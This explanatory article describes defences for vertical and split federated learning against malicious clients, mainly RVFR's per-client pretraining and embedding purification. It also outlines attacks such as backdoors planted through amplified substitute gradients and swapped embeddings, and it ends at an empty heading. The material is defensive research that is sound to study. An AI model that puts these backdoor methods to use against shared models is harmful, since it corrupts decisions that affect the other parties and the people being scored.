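# Defending split and federated learning against malicious participants by pretraining each client separately

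## How clients and a server train one model, and where a dishonest client can interfere

Federated learning methods let several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party, or client, keeps its records on its own machines and exchanges only numbers computed from them with a coordinating server. Google proposed the idea in 2016 for training across millions of phones (Liu, Kang and colleagues, *Vertical Federated Learning*, 2022), and organisations soon adapted it for joint work on data they could not share.

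Because the raw data stay with the clients, the server has no easy way to check whether a client computed its numbers honestly. False numbers from one client can spoil what the server learns and, through the server, what the other clients learn. Per-client pretraining defends against that spread by having the server train each client's part of the network with that client alone before training a joint model on the results. The step comes from *RVFR* (2021), a NeurIPS workshop paper by Liu, Xie and colleagues on a robust form of vertical federated learning. It is called quarantine training there and is the first of the method's four stages.

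Suppose a bank wants to predict which customers will default on a loan. It has their account histories and knows which past borrowers failed to repay. A retailer has records of what many of the same people buy, and an insurer has their claims. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2023), in a survey also titled *Vertical Federated Learning*, use a similar example of a bank with credit histories and a retailer with shopping histories. How such parties can train a model together depends on how the data are divided between them. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes horizontal federated learning, where clients hold the same features of different samples, from vertical federated learning, where clients hold different features of the same samples.

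### Horizontal federated learning

In the horizontal case, the bank's partners would be other banks. Yang and colleagues give the example of two regional banks that have few customers in common but record much the same information about their customers. Every client can therefore run the same complete network.

Training goes in rounds. The server sends the current weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to all clients. Each client trains the network for a while on its own customers' data and returns the new weights, which the server averages in proportion to how much data each client has. If client i holds n_i of the n samples and returns weights w_i, the new common weights are w = Σ_i (n_i/n) w_i. This procedure is usually called federated averaging. At the end, every client has the same model and uses it independently.

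### Split learning and SplitFed

In federated averaging, each client must run the whole network, which may be too much for a phone or a medical sensor. Split learning divides the network in two. The client runs the lower layers, called its feature extractor, and the server runs the upper layers. For each batch of samples, the client sends the server the extractor's output, a list of numbers called an embedding (often "smashed data" in split learning papers), along with the correct answers, or labels. The server completes the prediction and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was. It then updates its own layers and sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding, which shows how a small change to each number in the embedding would raise or lower the loss. The client uses this gradient to adjust its extractor.

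In the original scheme, several clients take turns training with the server. Each client trains for a fixed number of batches, and the next starts from the weights its predecessor left on both sides of the cut (Park, Quek and Seo, *Pigeon-SL*, 2025). In a U-shaped variant, the client runs the last few layers as well as the first, so it can compute the loss itself and never has to reveal its labels (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, 2025).

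Taking turns leaves all clients but one idle. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Mahawaga Arachchige and colleagues, 2022) proposed a hybrid in which all clients work at the same time, sending embeddings to the main server and receiving gradients back. At the end of each round, a second server averages the clients' extractors, as in federated averaging, and returns the average to every client, so they all begin the next round with the same extractor. The main server can also train a copy of its own layers for each client and average the copies. Alternatively, it can keep one copy and update it with one client's embeddings after another, in random order.

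### Vertical federated learning, one step at a time

The bank, the retailer and the insurer cannot average their extractors, because the retailer's takes purchases as input and the insurer's takes claims. Each client keeps its own extractor. The server uses a joint model, the upper layers of the network, to combine the embeddings from all clients.

The party with the labels, the bank in the example, normally runs the server. Since the bank also has account histories, it runs a feature extractor too and counts as client 1, with the retailer as client 2 and the insurer as client 3. Liu, Kang and colleagues treat a label holder without features as a variant. *RVFR* uses this variant, in which the server has the labels and the clients have all the features. The notation is the same either way. Before training starts, the parties identify the customers they have in common, usually by private set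 intersection, a cryptographic technique that finds the shared identifiers without revealing the other records.

Let M be the number of clients. Client i holds features x_i about a customer and has a feature extractor f_i with weights θ_i. Let y be the label and S the joint model. One training step runs as follows.

1. The server picks a batch of customers and sends their identifiers to all clients.
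2. Client i computes the embedding h_i = f_i(x_i) for each customer and sends it to the server.
3. The server places the M embeddings end to end, computes the prediction ŷ = S(h_1, ..., h_M) and compares it with the label to get the loss ℓ(ŷ, y).
4. The server updates the weights of S and sends client i its returned gradient, g_i = ∂ℓ/∂h_i.
5. Client i applies the chain rule to turn g_i into a gradient for θ_i, and updates its extractor.

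Training minimises the average loss over all n customers, (1/n) Σ_j ℓ(S(h_1^(j), ..., h_M^(j)), y^(j)), where j indexes the customers. Liu, Xie and colleagues add a term that limits the complexity of the extractors. In their experiments, each client sends an embedding of 32 numbers per customer in each step and receives a gradient of the same length. The retailer receives only g_2, not the labels, the weights of S or the insurer's embeddings.

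Making a prediction for a new loan applicant takes steps 1 to 3, ending with ŷ. Every client has to take part, which distinguishes vertical from horizontal federated learning as much as the division of the data does. Amalanshu, Sirvi and Inouye (2024), in *Decoupled Vertical Federated Learning for Practical Training on Vertically Partitioned Data*, point out that the server can't make a prediction if even one embedding is missing.

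### The channels from one client to another

A dishonest client is one that departs from the agreed procedure, whether because its owner means harm or because an intruder has taken over its machines. The table shows what such a client controls in each arrangement and how its interference reaches the other clients.

| Arrangement | What a dishonest client controls | How it reaches the other clients |
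|---|---|---|
| Horizontal federated learning | Its data, its labels, the weights it returns | The averaged weights of the whole network |
| Sequential split learning | Its data, its labels, its embeddings, the extractor weights it hands on | The extractor weights from which the next client starts; the server's weights, and through them later returned gradients |
| SplitFed | Its data, its labels, its embeddings, the extractor weights it submits | The averaged extractor weights; the server's weights, and through them later returned gradients |
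| Vertical federated learning | Its data, its embeddings, its own private extractor | The server's weights; the returned gradients, in the same step as well as later ones |

Studies differ in how much of this control they give the attacker, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026), an attacker in SplitFed can change the data, labels, embeddings and weights, alone or together. The attacker in *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022) can rewrite the weights and gradients on its own clients, a fifth of the total, and also knows the honest clients' gradients. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (2023) has a much weaker attacker, who can falsify its own training data but cannot influence the averaging. A defence that works against mislabelled data may well fail against a client that submits arbitrary weights.

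The same manipulation can also matter more in one arrangement than in another. Park and colleagues consider a client that alters the returned gradients before applying them to its extractor. In sequential split learning, the next client receives the damaged extractor directly. In the vertical case, the extractor stays with its owner, so the damage reaches other participants only through the embeddings.

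A false embedding from one client can still affect the others, because all M embeddings of a customer go into one prediction. If the insurer sends a false h_3, the loss for that customer changes, and g_1 and g_2 generally change with it. The false h_3 also distorts the update to the weights of S, which the server uses to compute every client's returned gradients from then on. The retailer can therefore end up with a worse extractor even if it follows the procedure exactly. Liu, Xie and colleagues introduced quarantine training because an attacker can disturb the server's training in this way and pass errors on to honest clients. During pretraining, the server replaces S with a small temporary head for each client, so no other client's embedding enters the calculation. Separate heads don't address the extractor weights that clients would still share in split learning and SplitFed.

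Two remedies from horizontal federated learning are of little use in vertical federated learning. The first is to compare clients' updates and discount outliers, which the server can do when all clients train the same network. Vertical clients embed different kinds of data, such as purchases and insurance claims, and Liu, Xie and colleagues say robust vertical training is hard because of this lack of clear redundancy. The second remedy is to expel a suspected client. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, note that every prediction needs all clients, so excluding one typically means rebuilding the entire system. They conclude that limiting the harm is preferable to detection alone.

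### Attacks during training and attacks at prediction time

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks by the stage at which they occur. In poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data or the model's weights during training, while in evasion, an attacker alters an input so that the finished model gives a wrong answer.

Poisoning attacks can have different aims. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, so the bank's default predictions get worse for everyone, and the bank may notice. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to give a chosen output whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, without changing its ordinary predictions. A retailer with a backdoor in the bank's model could make selected applicants pass as safe borrowers while the model scored everyone else as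 before. Researchers therefore report two measures, both of which are high for a successful backdoor: the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's output, and clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over the data both in training and at prediction time. Vertical federated learning gives a dishonest client both kinds of control. In horizontal federated learning, as *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) observes, each client uses the finished model separately, whereas in the vertical case the attacker takes part in every prediction and can alter the embedding as it does so. Zhao and colleagues add that a trigger placed in the embedding is not bound by the limits on real inputs, such as the valid range of a pixel. However,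 the attacker does not see the labels, so it has trouble finding the training samples to which it should attach the trigger.

A client can also behave honestly during training and cheat only afterwards. Liu, Xie and colleagues write this attack as an optimisation problem. With S fixed and the honest embeddings h_benign given, the dishonest clients look for embeddings h_adv that minimise ℓ(S(h_adv, h_benign), y_A), where y_A is the output they want. Pretraining is over by then and offers no protection. *RVFR* defends against this attack with feature purification, a later stage in which the server estimates and removes the corrupted part of the combined embeddings for every prediction.

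### What the defence takes for granted

Early work on federated learning focused more on protecting private data than on preventing sabotage. Yang and colleagues describe a typical horizontal system with honest clients and an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure but tries to learn private data from what it receives. Participants in the vertical systems they describe are typically honest but curious too, so neither typical system includes a participant who sends false numbers.

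Liu, Xie and colleagues instead distrust the clients and trust the server. They have to trust the server because it computes every gradient returned to the clients and could mislead any client or group of clients. They also assume that the labels, which the server holds, are correct. This is reasonable when the bank itself knows who defaulted, but not in ordinary split learning, where a client sends labels along with its embeddings and can falsify the labels.

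The threat model also assumes that at most αM of the M clients are dishonest, where α is small. During training, these clients try to plant a backdoor, so their extractors behave normally on samples without the trigger. Only a small fraction β of the training samples contains the trigger. The threat model excludes untargeted poisoning, although it could spread between clients by the same route.

The attacker's knowledge, however, is almost unlimited, since it knows every client's features and all the labels. Zhao and colleagues consider even much weaker assumptions unrealistic. They argue that the server doesn't have to tell clients what the task is, and that a dishonest client will probably not know how many classes there are, let alone which samples belong to them. None of the attacks they reviewed is feasible without this knowledge. A retailer working with a bank could presumably guess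 that the model concerns credit, but it would still not know who defaulted. When designing a defence, it is safer to overestimate the attacker than to underestimate it, but attack success rates measured under such assumptions probably overstate the danger in practice.

If the server is honest and the labels are correct, separate pretraining prevents clients from interfering with each other's training, however many of them are dishonest. The limits on α and β matter afterwards, when the server builds a joint model from embeddings that may include false ones. *RVFR* proves that purification recovers the true embeddings if more than half of the clients send uncorrupted ones and certain other conditions hold. For the proof to apply to the bank, the retailer and the insurer, at most one of them can be dishonest.

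## Pretraining each client alone with the server

In per-client pretraining, the server trains with one client at a time and uses a temporary head in place of the joint model. The server and client exchange embeddings and gradients as they do in ordinary vertical training. Liu, Xie and colleagues describe the method as the single-client case of the algorithm in *VAFL* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2020). A server that can already run vertical training should therefore need little new software.

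### The procedure

With client i, the stage runs as follows.

1. The server creates a temporary head S_i with weights φ_i. The head takes as many numbers as client i's embedding contains. Client i sets starting weights θ_i for its extractor f_i.
2. The server picks a batch of customers. Client i computes h_i = f_i(x_i) for each of them and sends the embeddings.
3. The server computes the predictions S_i(h_i), compares them with the labels and updates φ_i.
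4. The server sends back the returned gradient ∂ℓ/∂h_i, and client i uses it to update θ_i.
5. The two repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of iterations.
6. Client i runs the finished extractor on every customer in the training set, and the server records the resulting embeddings. The client stores the extractor, which it will need for every later prediction.

After doing this with each client, the server joins the M recorded embeddings of each customer end to end to form one column of a matrix H, which it uses in all later stages. With four clients and 32 numbers per embedding, as in one of the *RVFR* experiments, each column has 128 numbers.

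Liu, Xie and colleagues don't specify a stopping rule, an order for the clients or the head's layers. They describe "a temporary global model" whose input matches the client's embedding, which suggests a separate head for each client, but they don't say whether the server starts each one from fresh weights. Because all embeddings in their experiments have the same length, a program that reused one head for every client would run without error, but it would defeat the purpose of the stage, as a later calculation shows.

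The procedure implies that the extractors are frozen after pretraining, though this is never stated explicitly. The server disconnects from all clients once pretraining ends, and in the last stage it trains only its own model. Clients receive no gradients after the first stage, so honest clients have nothing to update their extractors with.

### Why one client cannot change another's extractor

In joint training, client i updates its extractor with step size η by

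θ_i ← θ_i − η (∂h_i/∂θ_i)ᵀ ∂ℓ(S(h_1, ..., h_M), y)/∂h_i.

The client computes the first factor, ∂h_i/∂θ_i, from its own data and weights. The second factor is the gradient the server returns, which depends on the embeddings of all M clients. Chen and colleagues contrast this with horizontal federated learning, where the server adds up updates that clients computed separately. In the vertical case, the clients' models are "coupled by the loss function", so updating one requires information from the others.

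The returned gradient also depends on the weights of S, which in turn depend on all earlier embeddings. A false embedding in step 10 can therefore still affect an honest client's gradient in step 1,000, even if its sender has behaved honestly since.

Asynchronous training, in which clients send updates whenever they are ready, makes the dependence last longer. In *VAFL*, the server keeps the latest embedding each client has sent for each customer and uses it until a new one arrives. A dishonest client could send one set of false embeddings and then stop sending updates, and the server would keep using them to compute the other clients' gradients. Chen and colleagues consider a version in which the server requests a fresh embedding once the old one passes a certain age. This helps with slow clients, but a dishonest client can reply with another false embedding.

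During per-client pretraining, the loss for client i is

L_i(θ_i, φ_i) = (1/n) Σ_j ℓ(S_i(f_i(x_i^(j))), y^(j)),

and the updates are θ_i ← θ_i − η ∂L_i/∂θ_i and φ_i ← φ_i − η ∂L_i/∂φ_i. No other client's embedding appears in any of these expressions. The complexity penalty that Liu, Xie and colleagues add to the loss doesn't change this, because it is a sum of separate terms, one for each extractor.

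An honest client's extractor ends up the same whatever the other clients do. No other client influences the starting values of θ_i and φ_i, and each update uses only θ_i, φ_i, client i's features and the labels, so no other client influences the values after any step. If the starting weights, batches and arithmetic are the same, the finished extractor is identical to the last digit.

The server and the labels can still influence each client's extractor. Liu, Yi and Chen (2020) point out in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* that the party with the labels can plant a backdoor by sending the gradients of a different loss. Pretraining protects a client from this no better than joint training does. Amalanshu and colleagues remove the returned gradient. Each client instead trains its extractor as part of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress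 its input and then reconstruct it. Neither the server nor a false label can then influence the extractor, but the extractor also gets no information about the task. The retailer's extractor would have to preserve whatever varies most in people's shopping, whether or not it has anything to do with repaying loans.

### A worked example with two clients

Suppose the server predicts ŷ = h_1 + h_2, the target y is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(ŷ − y)². Client 1 computes h_1 = w_1 x_1, with w_1 = 0.5 and x_1 = 1, and the step size is 0.1. The server returns the gradient ŷ − y to client 1. Because x_1 = 1, this is also the gradient for w_1.

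If client 2 honestly sends h_2 = 0.5, the prediction is correct, so w_1 doesn't change. If client 2 sends −3 instead, the prediction is −2.5 and the gradient is −3.5, so w_1 rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.85. When client 1 trains alone, the prediction is h_1, so client 2's number has no effect.

| Training | h_2 | Prediction | Gradient for w_1 | New w_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
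| Joint | −3 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 0.85 |
| Alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| Alone | −3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 |

Researchers have used systems of the same form as this simple example. In the basic framework of Liu, Yi and Chen, the server adds up the clients' outputs, turns the sum into a prediction and sends every client the gradient of the loss with respect to the sum. An error that one client causes therefore reaches all the others in full.

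If client 2 keeps sending −3 in joint training, w_1 moves towards 4, because 4 − 3 = 1. Client 1 has learned to cancel out the false number. If client 2 sends an honest 0.5 once the model is in use, the prediction will be 4.5 instead of 1. When client 1 trains alone with the server, w_1 moves towards 1.

So far the server has had no weights. Suppose it now predicts ŷ = a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2, with both weights starting at 1, and client 2 sends a false embedding of −3 once. The server's update changes a_1 to 1.175 and a_2 to −0.05. Suppose also that client 1 ignores the gradient from that step, so w_1 is still 0.5, and client 2 sends an honest 0.5 from then on. The next prediction is 1.175 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5625, and the gradient returned to client 1 is 1.175 × (0.5625 − 1), or about −0.51, whereas it would have been 0 without the false embedding.

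When client 1 trains alone, w_1 changes even if both clients are honest and their sum is already correct, because client 1 has to match the whole target by itself. Client 2 has to do the same in its own session. If both succeed, each outputs about 1 and the sum is about 2, twice the target. The server therefore has to train a joint model on the finished embeddings instead of adding the clients' outputs.

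### Choosing the head, the order and the stopping point

The simplest trainable head is a single linear layer that turns the 32 numbers of an embedding into one score for each class. The server discards the head after pretraining, so there is good reason to keep it small. A head with several layers can separate classes that the embedding leaves mixed up, but this ability is lost with the head. With a small head, the extractor, which the client keeps, has to learn more of the separation.

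A head with no trainable weights is probably too small. Liu, Yi and Chen compared a server that only adds up the clients' outputs with one that concatenates them and passes them through an extra layer of 32 units. The second server raised accuracy from 95.7% to 97.1% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 88.5% to 88.7% on NUS-WIDE, a set of photographs with text tags. They measured this in joint training with two feature-holding clients, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what a temporary head needs. A fixed head that applies softmax directly to the embedding also reveals the label through the signs of the gradient it returns.

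The sessions share no variables, so the server can train with the clients one after another, in any order, or all in parallel and get the same extractors. Sequential training needs memory for only one head at a time, but its total time is the sum of all sessions. Parallel training takes as long as the slowest client's session.

Running clients in parallel is much harder in joint training. Liu, Kang and colleagues note that asynchronous methods can leave the server with stale information, which may harm the model, and that handling the inconsistencies may take extra computation. One of Chen and colleagues' convergence proofs requires a step size of at most 1/(4(1 + D)L), where D is the greatest permitted delay, counted in updates, and L measures how sharply the gradient can change. Raising D from 1 to 9 cuts this limit to a fifth of its value. Parallel pretraining avoids this problem because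 the server never combines a fresh embedding from one client with an old one from another.

Parallel sessions also limit the harm from a client that stops responding. Amalanshu and colleagues describe the dilemma in joint training. If the server waits for the missing embedding, training may never resume. If it sets a deadline, its input is incomplete, and a late message may arrive in the next round and be mistaken for the answer to a different request. Labelling each message with its customers and round prevents such mix-ups but doesn't supply the missing embedding. In pretraining, a missing client interrupts only its own session. When sessions run one after another, it can still delay the clients after it, so the server should set a time limit and move on.

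The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the training data. The *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, which accompanies a 2022 paper by four of the five researchers behind *RVFR*, lists 100 epochs, batches of 64 samples and a learning rate of 0.005. These settings could serve as a starting point, but they are for joint training, and a client alone with a small head may need more or less training.

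A fixed number of epochs is easy to check, and no client can influence it. But it treats all clients alike, and the retailer's purchase records may take far longer to learn from than the insurer's claims. The server can instead hold back some labelled customers, measure the loss of S_i on them after every epoch, and stop when the loss no longer improves. This rule preserves isolation as long as the server uses only a client's own head to decide when to stop training that client. A dishonest client can prolong its session by manipulating its embeddings, so the rule also needs a maximum number of epochs.

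### Freezing the extractors or training them further

Once the server has a joint model, it could resume sending gradients to the clients to train their extractors jointly. This could improve accuracy, but the returned gradient would again be the derivative of ℓ(S(h_1, ..., h_M), y), so it would depend on every client's embedding, which pretraining each client separately had prevented.

In the two-client example, suppose client 1 has finished pretraining with w_1 = 1, and the server then starts joint training with the simple sum. If client 2 sends −3, the prediction is −2 and w_1 goes to 1.3 in one step. With enough steps it reaches 4, as it would without pretraining. Limiting the size of the returned gradient only slows this down. With a limit of 0.5, w_1 moves at most 0.05 per step, but 50 steps still take it from 1 to 3.5.

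Freezing an extractor protects it only if it was trained in isolation. *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) also freezes the extractors while the server trains the rest of the system, but it trains them jointly beforehand, so a dishonest client could already have damaged them, and freezing would make the damage permanent. Joint training is reasonable in *CoPur* because the clients are sensors belonging to the server's owner, who can protect them during training. *CoPur* itself warns that a malicious party in vertical federated learning will probably attack during training as well as afterwards.

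Freezing the extractors also lets the server collect the embeddings only once. The server builds the later stages of *RVFR* from the embeddings it recorded at the end of pretraining. If an extractor changed after that, it would produce different embeddings for the same customers, and the server's models would no longer fit them. With frozen extractors, the server can try several joint models offline without contacting the clients again.

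Extractors go out of date, for instance when people's shopping habits change. The safe way to update them is to repeat the pretraining on new data, again with each client alone. If the server keeps the temporary heads, it can continue from where each session ended and save some time. Afterwards, the server has to record new embeddings and retrain its own models. A compromise would be to send the clients gradients computed from purified embeddings. The honest clients' extractors would then be only as safe as the purification is accurate, and the step-by-step argument for isolation would no longer apply.

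Only honest clients can be relied on to keep the extractor frozen, because it is on the client's own machines and the server cannot check whether it has changed.

### What breaks the isolation

The argument for isolation holds only if nothing in client i's session depends on another client. An implementation can violate this condition in several ways, some easy to overlook.

- The server may reuse a head. Take a head that predicts ŷ = a h, with a = 1 at the start, and let client 2 train first with h_2 = −3. After one step, a is −0.2. If client 1 continues with this head, its prediction is −0.1 and its returned gradient is 0.22, so w_1 falls from 0.5 to 0.478. With a fresh head it would have risen to 0.55. One false embedding has turned client 1's training in the wrong direction. Starting all heads from the same fixed weights is harmless, provided no client has influenced those weights.

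- Clients may share normalisation statistics. Many networks rescale their inputs using running averages of the mean and spread. If the server keeps one set of averages for everybody, a client that sends enormous numbers changes the rescaling of the other clients' embeddings, and their gradients change too.

- The heads may share an optimiser. Common optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients and use them to set the next step. If the server resets the head's weights between clients but forgets these averages, the previous client's gradients enter the next client's first updates. In parallel training, a similar problem arises if the server limits the total size of all gradients together. One client with huge gradients then makes the server shrink everyone else's, which can bring honest clients' training almost to a halt.

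- Clients may supply the labels. A false label affects every session that uses it. In the two-client example, changing the target from 1 to 0 moves w_1 to 0.45 instead of 0.55, even though client 1 trains alone. If each client provides labels only for its own session, the damage stays there, but a common label source has to be trustworthy.

- The server may tune settings on the joint result. Suppose it tries eight combinations of learning rate and number of epochs, and keeps the one that gives the best joint model. A dishonest client can influence that choice through its embeddings, and with it the honest clients' extractors. The influence is limited, since each honest extractor can only end up as one of eight versions, all of them trained in isolation. It is still avoidable if the server chooses each client's settings by the loss of that client's own head, or fixes them in advance.

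- The training set may depend on all clients. As Amalanshu and colleagues note, joint training can use only samples that every party holds. A dishonest insurer could withhold most of its customers when the parties match their records, leaving the retailer with little to learn from. For pretraining, the server can instead match records with each client separately and use all the customers it shares with that client. It needs the smaller common set only for the joint model.

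- The sessions may draw on one stream of random numbers. If the server uses the stream to pick batches for one client after another, a client that prolongs its session changes which batches the next client gets. This does little harm by itself, but the extractors are then no longer exactly reproducible, so the server can't detect other leaks by repeating a session and comparing the weights. A separate seed for each client solves the problem.

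### The dishonest client's own extractor

Pretraining each client alone with the server stops a malicious client from affecting other clients' extractors, but the client can still plant a backdoor in its own extractor during this stage.

The backdoor attack that Liu, Xie and colleagues use in their experiments comes from Liu, Yi and Chen and needs nothing from other clients. The attacker has to know one training sample from the class it wants the model to output. When the server returns the gradient for that sample, the attacker saves a copy. For every sample that contains the trigger, it replaces the real gradient with the saved one, multiplied by 10 in most of the original experiments. This pushes the extractor's output for triggered samples towards the embeddings of the chosen class. The attacker uses the correct gradients for all other samples, so its extractor works normally on them.

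A server with trainable layers might learn the true labels of the triggered samples from their altered embeddings, which would make the backdoor fail. To prevent this, the attacker sends random numbers for those samples during training and sends the poisoned embeddings only when the model is in use. Both tricks work the same way with a temporary head as with a joint model, because the attacker needs only its own embeddings and the gradients returned to it.

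The attacker doesn't have to corrupt its extractor. In the last step of pretraining, the server records whatever embeddings the client sends, and it can't check whether they came from the extractor it has just helped to train. *Breaking Cross-View Associations* (Tasneem, 2026) describes an attack that would suit this step. The attacker uses a few known labels to sort its samples into groups, and consistently replaces the embeddings of one group with those of the group most unlike it. The server learns to associate the wrong embeddings with each class, and its predictions fail when the attacker later sends the right ones. In Tasneem's experiments with two parties in joint training, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. An anomaly detector flagged no more than 1.5% of the swapped embeddings on any of three datasets, because each was a normal embedding of another sample. Separate pretraining would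 keep the honest client's extractor intact, but the joint model would still learn from the swapped embeddings.

Liu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the server's model still needs protection after pretraining, and they leave this to the later stages. Their experiments test all the stages together, so they don't show how much pretraining contributes to the method's success.

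## Training the joint model on features that may be corrupted

Even after separate pretraining, a dishonest insurer supplies part of each customer's column in H, the matrix of recorded embeddings, and part of the input for every later loan decision.

Liu, Xie and colleagues therefore added three more stages to *RVFR*. The server learns what normal combined embeddings look like, uses this to repair the columns of H, and trains the joint model on the repaired columns. It repairs each new applicant's embeddings the same way before making a prediction.

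### Using the other clients to repair a false embedding

Corrupted features can be repaired because the clients' data contain overlapping information. Someone with a high income tends to have a large bank balance, buy expensive things and insure a new car, so the embeddings from the bank, the retailer and the insurer vary together.

In the extreme case, each of the three clients sends a single number, and honest clients always send the same one. Normal combined embeddings then have the form (a, a, a) and lie on a line in three-dimensional space. If the bank and the retailer send 1 and the insurer sends −3, the server receives (1, 1, −3), which is off the line. The server has to work out which point on the line it would have received if all the clients were honest.

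The nearest point has the average of the three numbers, −1/3, in every position, so the insurer can move the result as far as it likes by sending a larger number. *CoPur* shows that the same happens in higher dimensions, where the error grows in proportion to the false part of the embedding unless that part is at right angles to the normal pattern. If the server instead picks the point with the smallest sum of absolute differences, it gets the median, which is 1 whatever the insurer sends. *RVFR* extends this idea to long embeddings and more complicated patterns.

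### Learning the normal pattern from poisoned data

The server has to learn the pattern from H, and some columns of H may contain poison. In the second stage, it splits H into two matrices of the same size, H = L + E, where L contains the true embeddings and E the errors. An autoencoder represents the pattern, with an encoder, enc, that turns a column into a short code and a decoder, dec, that turns the code back. The server solves

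minimise ‖enc(L)‖₂,₁ + λ‖Eᵀ‖₂,₁ over L, E and the weights of enc and dec,

subject to H = L + E and L = dec(enc(L)).

Here ‖A‖₂,₁ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of a matrix A. Each row of enc(L) contains one position of the code for all customers, so the first term favours codes in which many positions are zero for every customer, which gives the pattern few dimensions. The rows of Eᵀ are the columns of E, one per customer, so the second term favours errors that affect few customers. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

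No real network reproduces its input exactly, so Liu, Xie and colleagues replace the second constraint with a penalty, ρ‖L − dec(enc(L))‖²_F, which is the sum of squared reconstruction errors multiplied by a weight ρ. The server alternates between adjusting L and adjusting the autoencoder.

The theory behind this stage is older. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, studied the linear version, in which the true columns lie in a flat subspace with r dimensions. They minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖Eᵀ‖₂,₁ subject to H = L + E, where ‖L‖\*, the sum of the singular values of L, is a convex substitute for the number of dimensions. The solution gives exactly the right subspace if the fraction β of corrupted columns satisfies

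β/(1 − β) ≤ 9/(121μr).

μ measures how unevenly the customers are spread over the dimensions. Its best value is 1, and it grows when a few customers define a dimension by themselves. If only one customer has an unusual combination of features, no method can determine whether the combination is real or poison.

With μ = 1, the bound permits only 6.9% of columns to be corrupted when r = 1 and 0.7% when r = 10. If 1% of the columns are corrupt, r can be at most 7. Real embeddings would also contain some ordinary noise. To guarantee approximate recovery in that case, Xu and colleagues replace 121 with 1,024 in the bound, which makes it about eight times as strict. They also show that no algorithm can separate true columns from false ones once β reaches 1/(r + 1), unless it can assume more about the true columns. For r = 10 that limit is 9.1%, far above the 0.7% for which they can guarantee recovery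 without noise.

Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that their autoencoder finds the same subspace if it is linear with no bias terms, has a code of exactly r positions and has orthonormal weight matrices. The key step is showing that ‖enc(L)‖₂,₁ is at least ‖L‖\*, and equals it when the encoder picks out the principal directions of L. They have no such proof for the nonlinear autoencoders they use in practice, and gradient descent may not find the best solution anyway. The guarantee for the next stage assumes that the autoencoder has learned the right pattern.

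### Confining the error to a few clients

The second stage finds the pattern, but not the true embeddings of the corrupted customers. If a whole column is arbitrary, there is nothing left to recover it from. But a dishonest insurer can falsify only its own part of a column, and the third stage uses this fact.

For each combined embedding h, the server looks for a clean embedding dec(enc(l)) and an error e with h = dec(enc(l)) + e. The vector l is the quantity it adjusts, and e has one block e_i for each client. Ideally the server would choose l so that as few blocks of e as possible differ from zero, which means blaming as few clients as possible. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. The server instead solves

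minimise Σ_i ‖[h − dec(enc(l))]_i‖ over l,

where [·]_i is client i's block and ‖·‖ its length. In the example with three numbers, this is the sum of absolute differences, and the solution is the median. Squaring the lengths would give the nearest point, and with it the average.

The purified embedding is ĥ = dec(enc(l)) for the best l. In the fourth stage, the server trains the joint model S on the purified embeddings and the labels by minimising (1/n) Σ_j ℓ(S(ĥ^(j)), y^(j)). For a new applicant, the server repeats the third stage and feeds the result to S. The limit on β no longer matters because the server purifies one applicant at a time, so the insurer can falsify its embedding for every applicant without making the repair any harder.

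### The recovery theorem

Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that under certain conditions purification returns the true embedding exactly. Let g be a number of clients greater than M/2, and suppose at least g clients send their true embeddings. The last layer of the decoder must be linear, and the autoencoder must reproduce every clean embedding. Let v be any nonzero vector that the last layer can produce, which includes every difference between two clean embeddings. The main condition is that for every such v and every set A of g clients,

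Σ_{i in A} ‖v_i‖ > Σ_{i not in A} ‖v_i‖.

In other words, any g clients together must register more of the difference between two customers than the remaining M − g clients do.

The proof is short. Call the true embedding h\* and let A be a set of g clients that sent their true blocks. The server compares h\* with some other clean embedding h\* − v. If it chooses h\*, the residual is zero for the clients in A and ‖e_i‖ for the others. If it chooses h\* − v, the residual is ‖v_i‖ for each client in A. For each of the others it is ‖e_i + v_i‖, which is at least ‖e_i‖ − ‖v_i‖. The total for h\* − v is therefore at least

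Σ_{i not in A} ‖e_i‖ + Σ_{i in A} ‖v_i‖ − Σ_{i not in A} ‖v_i‖.

By the condition, this is more than Σ_{i not in A} ‖e_i‖, the total for h\*. The true embedding therefore has the smallest total, however large the errors are.

Suppose at least eight of ten clients are honest, so M = 10 and g = 8. For a given v, the condition is hardest to meet for the set of eight that leaves out the two clients with the largest blocks. Any two clients' blocks must therefore make up less than half of the total length. If all ten blocks have length 1, the eight total 8 and the other two total 2. If the two largest blocks have lengths 4 and 3 and the other eight have length 1, the totals are 8 and 7, and recovery still works. With lengths 5 and 4, the totals are 8 and 9, and recovery is no longer guaranteed.

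Under the same condition, the ideal problem of finding an explanation with as few dishonest clients as possible gives the right answer. If two of ten clients are dishonest, a wrong explanation that also involved only two clients would differ from the truth in at most four blocks. If those four blocks were split into two pairs, the condition would require each pair to outweigh the other, which is impossible.

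### Redundancy between clients

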